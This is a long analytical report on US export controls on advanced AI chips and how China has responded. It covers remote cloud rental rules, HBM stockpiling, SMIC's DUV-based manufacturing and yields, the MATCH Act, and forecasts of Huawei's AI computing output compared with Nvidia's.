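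BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories and the companies that package chips for them. Previously, a factory could largely accept a customer's description of what its chip was for. Now it must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do this if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator.

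The approach makes sense because a factory can measure a chip much more easily than it can find out who is behind a shell company. But it came after Huawei had collected its dies. Analysts expected that stock to last through about 2025, and in the simulation on The Substrate, proxy manufacturing made up only a small share of China's supply for 2026.

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory. Each 910C carries eight stacks, so 1.45 million 910Cs would need 11.6 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei would need less than half of the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to make millions of Ascend dies. China's memory makers are much further behind, so a smuggled stack of memory may now help Huawei more than a smuggled die.

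The evidence for memory smuggling is weaker than for GPU smuggling. Chinese companies bought large quantities of HBM from South Korea before the December 2024 controls, and investigators who find Korean memory in an Ascend chip can't easily tell when it left the factory. Industry analysts suspect that intermediaries mount HBM on a cheap processor, because the rules are looser for finished products, and that the memory is then detached in China and reused. Prosecutors have brought no case like Operation Gatekeeper over HBM, and analysts have not established how many stacks China obtained this way.

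### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting computing power overseas. A company can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its code and data over the internet. GPUs there do the calculations and return the results. The customer can rent Blackwell chips that it couldn't import, and it doesn't have to supply the electricity. If the US government cuts off the service, the customer loses the computing power immediately, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working.

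Overseas rental grew because BIS did not treat selling computing capacity as an export. In October 2023 it required licences for chips exported to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Exporters understood this to cover a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but many did not think it covered an independent data centre with Chinese customers.

As late as 31 May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026) told exporters to seek licences for chips going to Chinese companies' foreign units, but did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop work already under way.

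Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the world's top ten importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the firm Sheppard. The lawyers think some of those chips probably went on to China, but they ask why a company would smuggle chips when it could apparently serve the same customers legally.

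The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to figures relayed by Singh. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. This estimate is higher, since a 60% addition would make rented chips 37.5% of the enlarged total, compared with the institute's 25% for the end of 2026.

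King's estimate depends on an assumed share of the American cloud, and neither figure comes from cloud companies' customer records, but both imply that renting is a large part of Chinese supply. Two calculations published in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is correct to within a factor of ten. A quarter of that would be 700,000 H100-equivalents. The simulation's forecast for smuggling in 2026 was about a tenth as much. Smuggling has gone on for several years, so its accumulated total must be larger, but renting probably still supplies several times more.

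King also thinks the controls on buying chips seem to be working overall. Both judgments can be true, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad partly as a result of those controls. But an analyst who counted only the chips inside China would overstate these companies' shortage of computing power.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign of how divided the government was over whether to act.

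The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the operator provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other countries under US arms embargoes. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or, according to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

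This is a low limit for companies that train leading models. A Chinese laboratory that rented 750 H100s for three months and got 40% of their rated speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which the Biden administration had proposed to control a model's weights. It could train a respectable small model, but not a frontier one.

The rule also covers several ways around the limit:

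- Sites that share work "as a unified whole" count as one data centre, even if they are in different countries.
- Indirect customers count. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company.
- Chips already installed count if their use changes. An operator that begins renting above the limit needs permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
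- Refusing to answer counts against the operator. If a data centre will not provide details of its customer checks, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt.

Operators that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or a registration system, depending on how many licences it grants.

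The most notable exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A data centre can run these for Chinese companies without a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. It should help retail and social media companies that rent chips for both purposes, but outsiders would find it hard to verify that a rented GPU was only ranking videos and not also training a chatbot.

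To curb smuggling, a separate provision now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Suppliers don't need a licence if the recipient is an American company or has an American parent, provided they report the shipments every month. American cloud companies therefore keep easier access to these countries, but they still need a licence if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates is also subject to a licence requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations.

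BIS also tightened the rule for chip factories, leaving them fewer ways to clear a chip when the designer comes from a country that needs licences for AI chips. The change affects more than Chinese front companies. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and will have trouble getting advanced chips made unless BIS has already approved them.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS has replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide allocations with a limit on what data centres may rent to companies from a short list of countries.

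### What the rule leaves open

It isn't clear that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that BIS lobbied for, would give the agency authority over cloud services, but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS is now claiming much of the same authority without it. A data-centre operator with a lot of money at stake might well challenge the rule in court, though no such challenge has settled the question yet.

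BIS also now maintains that its October 2023 rule always required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that broke this requirement "should" report themselves. National Law Review openly mocks this claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator that reports itself now may be admitting to an offence it had no reason to think existed.

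Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves "important questions" about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. BIS does not define "significant", though the term seems to mean the 12 million limit. Existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask who owns its customers, or who its customers' customers are.

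Chinese companies can also keep renting below the limit. A company could, for example, rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators in ten countries, giving it 7,000 GPUs with no single site above 12 million TPP. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, since training needs fast links between chips, and linking the sites would bring them over the limit. But it could serve users from all ten, because each request can go to a different site. The rule should therefore hinder training much more than inference. BIS can write to individual suppliers to require licences for particular customers, which might deal with the most blatant cases.

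The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without its supplier needing a licence, whereas the same rental in Malaysia would require one. American operators are, however, easier for US officials to investigate. Trump has talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer could not tell how his remarks might become policy.

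Enforcement still relies mainly on paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the records exporters must collect on how a data centre checks its customers. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no technical check on where the chips are, even though the Supermicro indictment describes people moving labels from real servers to fake ones.

A computer at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia could reply in two or three. Nvidia has developed similar software for customers who want it, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress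 in 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory.

Location checks would expose the kind of diversion alleged in the Supermicro case, if the chips stayed online and smugglers couldn't disable the software. They wouldn't detect remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner declared it to be. To control remote access, officials need to know who the customers are, and they will need help from governments in the region.

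BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use could help check the import figures, because ten thousand H100s at full load draw about seven megawatts before cooling, while a warehouse of dummy servers would draw almost nothing.

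## Have the equipment controls held back China's chip factories?

Chinese factories now make chips that BIS wrote its 2022 equipment rules to prevent. SMIC is well past the 14-nanometre threshold in those rules, and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is past the 18-nanometre threshold for DRAM. Both relied mostly on foreign machines. But neither has an EUV machine, and SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print chips, as a result.

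### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light's wavelength limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and send it through a film of water to sharpen the image. They can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print much finer lines in one exposure.

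The closest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart, and on a 5 nm-class chip about 30. The class names are trade labels and don't measure any feature. A factory without EUV has to build up these patterns in stages, which is called multipatterning. It can print every second line, etch those into the wafer, and then print the rest with another mask. It can also print a coarse pattern, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and strip away the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice gives four. Further exposures then cut the lines to shape.

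Each stage takes machine time and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. TSMC used this method to make its first 7 nm chips without EUV. SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980 machines, which the rules still allowed into China, were "perfectly capable" of 7 nm, and probably of more advanced processes if a chipmaker could ignore the cost or have it subsidised.

Making advanced chips this way considerably reduces output. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If each wafer also needed twice as many exposures as it would with better machines, each machine would finish half as many wafers. With half as many working chips on each wafer, the factory would get a quarter as many good chips per machine. Even if it doubled its machines, it would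 have only half the output.

The resulting chips are also less dense. According to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's plans, SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to add only 20%, while TSMC moves to a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so TSMC's chips would remain roughly twice as dense. David Dai of the broker Bernstein goes further, saying that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more."

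### Why AI chips suffer most

Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a large chip is more likely to have one than a small chip. If there are D defects per square millimetre and each chip has an area of A square millimetres, the share of chips with no defect is roughly e^(−D×A).

Epoch AI uses this to compare a phone chip with an AI chip. If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, there are about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that defect rate, the yield of an 800 mm² AI die, close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would be e^(−2.08), or about 12%. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 460 of the phone chips or 65 of the AI dies, so it would produce about 320 working phone chips or eight working AI dies.

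Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by using smaller dies. Its Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At Epoch's assumed defect rate, the yield would be 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one, which is not far from the 40% that insiders report. However, the Ascend 950 contains 40% less processor silicon than the 910C.

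The 70% figure is an assumption, and the formula underestimates the share of usable chips because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. The controls are also not the only cause of SMIC's low yields. SemiAnalysis also blames its immature processes and the difficulty of making large dies.

SMIC has kept expanding despite poor yields. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

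### Why no Chinese company makes HBM in volume

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds DRAM wafers thin, etches thousands of vertical holes through them and fills the holes with copper. It then stacks and connects eight or more of the dies. A single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 90% chance of being added correctly, 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

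The controls on ordinary memory have plainly not stopped CXMT, which is very good at making DRAM chips, the step before stacking. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that it has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of the year. The research firm TechInsights measured the smallest half-pitch on CXMT's fourth-generation process at 14.8 nanometres. CXMT claims 11.95 nanometres for its fifth generation, which it makes with quadruple patterning on DUV machines.

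CXMT is still at the trial stage with HBM. It has sent samples of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to several Chinese designers and reportedly started risk production, an early run before the process is fully qualified. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project, and its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai isn't due until the end of the year. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line in Wuhan since February 2024 but hasn't confirmed any production.

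SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to assign 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, six times as many as a year earlier, then 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch adopts these estimates as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so much of the 2026 increase will reach accelerators only in 2027. CXMT also has a reason to go slowly, because each wafer it moves to HBM, at a 25% yield, is one it can't use for ordinary memory, which is scarce and earns it a gross margin of about 85%.

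Huawei says its Ascend 950PR uses HBM of its own design, without naming a manufacturer, and Tom's Hardware accepts this. Epoch thinks the chip uses something closer to LPDDR, the slower memory in phones. In what appears to be a picture of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Slower memory would also suit the chip, which Huawei aims at the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth. If Epoch is right, the chip is no evidence that China can make HBM in quantity.

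### Foreign machines already in China

The US began trying to limit China's access to lithography machines before the 2022 rules. In July 2019, US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC, and in December 2020 the US put SMIC on the Entity List. The Netherlands extended its controls to ASML's best DUV machines in 2023.

Chinese companies used the time in between to stock up. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most of them probably make older kinds of chip. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that the three biggest American toolmakers increased their sales in China faster than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In July 2024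 the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, so many tools were probably still waiting for installation. The sales figures therefore understate how much capacity Chinese factories can add after a ban.

Differences between American and allied rules made stockpiling easier. According to SemiAnalysis, Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules on the understanding that their governments will act, but those governments often follow six months later or not at all. Neither government had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through another country. The rules also depend heavily on what a factory makes. An immersion machine that SMIC orders for 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm ones, and US officials can't easily tell which it is making.

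The machines also need maintenance, and their makers train the people who run them. Until October 2022, the makers could provide this support for advanced production, and industry sources told CSIS that it sometimes included developing new processes for Chinese clients. Support for older production lines was still legal as of November 2024. Engineers who service a 28 nm line may well be working on the same model of machine that SMIC uses to make Ascend chips.

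### Chinese machines and EUV research

Chinese toolmakers supply more than a quarter of their home market in 2026, up from less than a tenth five years earlier, according to Bernstein. They are strongest in etching and deposition, the steps that multipatterning uses most. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in these tools, though this is a modest benchmark because KLA specialises in inspection.

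Lithography is much harder. Shanghai Aishengna delivered China's first five home-grown immersion DUV machines in the summer of 2026, and its 28 nm programme has moved to trials in a working factory, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The programme is late, as a 2015 government roadmap had called for such machines before 2025. James puts Chinese output at five a year against ASML's 130. At that rate China would need 68 years to replace the 340 machines it already has. Production will surely speed up, but the new machines also have to match ASML's in precision and reliability, and it will take years of factory use to show whether they do.

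The same roadmap called for domestic EUV machines before 2030. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing one but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). At a Shanghai trade fair that autumn, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source but didn't switch it on. The company says the device contains 90% domestic parts and produces more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware suspects that the company measured the power at the glowing plasma, before the mirrors that collect the light lose much of it (*China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Sources for ASML's early EUV machines delivered up to 11 watts during exposures in 2012, and machines with 125 to 150 watts were still too slow for mass production.

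Besides a light source, a manufacturer needs extremely smooth mirrors, a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre, and masks and coatings that work with EUV light. Langdao expects to commercialise its source in three to five years. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. The experts are South Korean, and their country competes with China in chips, but their scepticism fits China's record. Ahn says he has yet to hear of anyone using an earlier, much-publicised Chinese DUV machine in mass production.

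### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close many of the gaps between American and allied rules. Its main provisions are as follows:

- The ban on DUV immersion machines would cover all of China instead of particular factories, so it would no longer matter what a buyer said it intended to make.
- The bill singles out five Chinese companies for tighter restrictions. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, describes the targets as factories with ties to SMIC, Huawei and the big memory makers.
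- Allied governments would have a limited time to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate text gives 150 days and a possible extension of 90, and the House text gives 240. After that Washington would apply its own controls to their companies.
- A March draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), also sought a "licensing policy of denial" for servicing machines at the restricted factories.

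The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has since returned as chief executive, helped revive the bill. Lawmakers softened its ban on servicing, so toolmakers could still maintain restricted machines if they got American permission.

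The bill's sponsors say that American rules are stricter than their allies' rules and that Beijing uses front companies to get around a "patchwork" of company-by-company restrictions (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the European Commission wants Congress to drop it. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

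The sponsors are right about the loophole, since a rule based on the buyer's stated purpose is weak when one machine can serve several purposes. But most of the buying happened before the bill. A ban on new machines would limit how far Chinese factories can grow, but the 340 already there would keep running. Restricting maintenance is the best way to limit their use, but Congress has just weakened that option. Cutting off maintenance also carries a risk. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that, if ASML withdrew, Shanghai Aishengna would take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from both.

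### LogicFolding

Huawei has responded to the density limit by stacking transistors. A normal processor has one layer of them. In a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, engineers divide the circuit between two dies and bond them together, so that twice as many transistors can fit in the same area. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the chip, which saves time and power. The dies need a very large number of connections between them, so manufacturers join the copper pads on each surface directly (hybrid bonding) instead of using the solder bumps found in HBM.

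Huawei launched its first such processor on 1 October 2026 in the Mate 90 Pro Max phone. According to Huawei's own figures, reported by Epoch, it has 54% higher density, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Folding the whole chip would have doubled the density, so only part of it seems to have two layers. Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, a density it equates with a 1.4 nm process. The transistors would still be 5 nm-class, and Epoch expects such a chip to trail a true 1.4 nm one in power efficiency, yield and cost. Huawei's density figures are also hard to compare with SMIC's, because they start from 155 million in 2025, well above the 113 million that Epoch gives for N+3.

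Huawei plans to refine its stacking process on phone chips before using it in its Ascend AI chips in 2030. In Epoch's yield example, both dies in a stack would work about half the time if each were 137 mm², but only 1% to 2% of the time if each were 800 mm², before any losses in bonding. Testing the dies first and stacking only good ones would help. Heat is just as serious a problem, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI accelerator hundreds, and a second layer makes the heat harder to remove. Nvidia will reportedly stack 1.6 nm-class logic in 2028. Epoch calculates that this would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for Huawei's 2028 Ascend chip.

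The equipment controls do little to stop Huawei trying. Epoch AI lists the main tools and whether export controls cover them:

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
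| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding individual dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls mainly make it harder to produce the vertical holes, which matter more once a chip has three or more layers. China's chip packagers and the memory maker YMTC already have relevant experience, and Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Epoch considers those sales a noisy signal because they don't show how buyers will use the machines.

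### Do SMIC's advanced chips show that the controls failed?

Measured against BIS's 14-nanometre threshold, the equipment controls failed, because SMIC makes tens of thousands of wafers of more advanced chips a month. Defenders of the controls reply that the aim was to make such chips scarce and expensive, which fits Sullivan's talk of keeping a lead. On that view, SMIC's 40% yield and chips half as dense as TSMC's look like success.

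High costs alone wouldn't stop China from making these chips, which weakens the defenders' argument about cost. Extra cost can drive a company out of a market where it has to compete on price, but Huawei's customers have few alternatives, and Beijing is willing to subsidise the chips because it treats them as a strategic necessity.

Huawei's output of AI accelerators is low, but the equipment controls aren't the main reason. SMIC can make more Ascend processors than Huawei can equip with memory. The memory shortage comes more from the December 2024 ban on HBM sales and CXMT's late start than from a lack of tools, because CXMT could still buy machines from Japan to etch the vertical holes in HBM. If the United States had controlled equipment but left HBM on sale, Huawei would probably be making far more accelerators today.

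The denial of EUV is the only equipment control that has clearly held. It has made each step beyond 7 nm slow and expensive for SMIC while TSMC moves ahead, though it didn't prevent 7 nm chips, which were always possible with DUV. Its effect should grow, since Epoch expects Chinese memory output to rise quickly and the weakness of each chip to become a more important limit on Huawei by 2028. SMIC would still lag somewhat without the controls, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all needed years to master EUV after they could buy it.

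## How much AI computing power can China produce itself?

Chinese companies will produce about a million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in 2026, most of it in Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia alone will produce more than 20 times as much. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish. It has relied on Korean HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled just before US restrictions took effect. That stock should run out this year, so output in 2027 and 2028 depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can make HBM to replace it.

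### Number of chips times performance per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. To compare them, Epoch divides each chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which performs 1,979 trillion such operations a second. Huawei's new Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older 910C has no native support for 8-bit numbers, so Epoch uses 16-bit speeds instead and counts it as about four-fifths of an H100.

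On this scale, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 each, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, or 3.9 each. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average nearly seven times as fast, so its total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch's range.

Huawei's chip count is growing faster than its computing power. It made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so 1.5 million would be nearly twice as many. But most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, and the 950 that is replacing them is slower because Huawei gave it smaller dies, which suit SMIC's low yields. The 2025 chips come to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents by the same method, so computing power would rise by about half.

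To reach the estimated 1.5 million, Huawei would also have to ship over 60% more accelerators in the second half of the year than in the first. It shipped 572,000 in the first half, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, which leaves about 930,000 for the second. Epoch's total includes 320,000 chips of one version, the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release only in the fourth quarter, so a delay of a few months would cut the total noticeably.

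### Where the memory comes from

Epoch based its estimate on how much memory Huawei can obtain, because Huawei has more processors than it can equip with memory. The chip counts below are Epoch's, and the last column applies Epoch's conversion to each model.

| Memory | Ascend model | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
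| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power, and foreign HBM supports more than two-fifths. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but the stockpile is better documented. SemiAnalysis counted 13 million stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers. Samsung delivered seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks a chip, those seven million are enough for up to 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, more chips than Huawei made in all of 2025.

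Epoch assumes that Huawei obtained 80% of the stockpile. Subtracting what Huawei used in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and allowing for chips that fail in packaging, leaves enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Using smuggled memory in 2025 left Huawei enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the table. Huawei can't repeat this in 2027 unless it finds a new foreign source.

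In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch's later figure for chips with Chinese HBM was close to that, at 240,000. But SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's total because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or for serving users at scale. Huawei instead gave the 950PR a narrower job, reading a user's prompt, which takes much calculation but less memory traffic. The scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which writes the reply. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so its 380,000 H100-equivalents are less useful for most other work.

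SemiAnalysis also estimated that if Huawei had had enough HBM to pair with every advanced processor from SMIC, it would have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Those would have as much computing power as about four million H100s, more than four times what Epoch expects Huawei to produce. This assumes that SMIC would have devoted the capacity to Huawei and met the yields SemiAnalysis forecast. Even allowing for a large error, the HBM ban has probably deprived Huawei of more computing power this year than the company will produce.

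### Why the forecasts differ

Chris McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's output of AI computing power would fall further behind Nvidia's through 2027. In his median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and the computing power it produced would fall from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. In his high case, Huawei would make twice as many chips each year, and the figure would fall from 5% to 2%. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and raise output by half in each of the next two years.

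The high case proved right for 2025. McGuire described it as twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department had estimated that all of China would produce 200,000 AI chips that year, about a quarter of what Huawei alone shipped.

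Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is midway between McGuire's two cases, but its share of just under 4% is about the same as in his high case. The shares agree partly because McGuire expected more from both companies, including 6.75 million chips from Nvidia, compared with Epoch's 5.9 million. He also scaled up published production figures instead of working from the supply of memory, so his forecast doesn't account for the foreign stockpile running out.

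Other forecasts for 2026 are much lower than Epoch's. CNAS expected 390,000 H200-equivalents (the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100). In the simulation on The Substrate, China acquired about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but about 70% of that came from licensed and smuggled chips, leaving at most 330,000 from Chinese factories.

Without the 950PR, Epoch's total would be 500,000, much nearer to these figures. A forecaster who expected HBM to cap Chinese output would leave out the 950PR, which may explain much of the difference. IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026 supports the higher estimate, since those chips would come to at least 290,000 H100-equivalents even if all were 950s.

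The choice of forecast affects the argument over H200 sales. CNAS thought Washington's cap allowed 890,000 H200s, which would match more than two years of Chinese production on its own forecast but only about one year of Huawei's output on Epoch's. On Epoch's forecast, the sales would still be a large addition, but smaller relative to domestic production than critics suggested.

### Projections for 2028 and 2030

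Epoch's projections depend heavily on what it assumes about HBM:

- With Chinese HBM only, Huawei's output rises to about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Huawei's share stays around 1% or lower throughout.
- If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers this implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price.
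- In an optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers process two million wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

The 1% figure is better understood as a floor than as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out smuggled memory and every chip that uses ordinary memory. One such chip, the 950PR, provides over 40% of Huawei's computing power this year. In 2026, Chinese HBM alone supports output equal to about 0.5% of Nvidia's, while Chinese memory of all kinds supports about 2%. Huawei's actual share in 2028 will depend on how many chips it sells without HBM.

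The 2030 case is even weaker as a forecast. It compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's two years earlier, which makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it would be. It also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Epoch had no specifications. Epoch guessed that the chip would reach 16 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, which normally implies 8 on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's September roadmap gives preliminary ratings of 28 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit and 7.2 for 8-bit. Epoch's guess was therefore too low for 4-bit work but about right for 8-bit work, so its total would change little on the scale it used.

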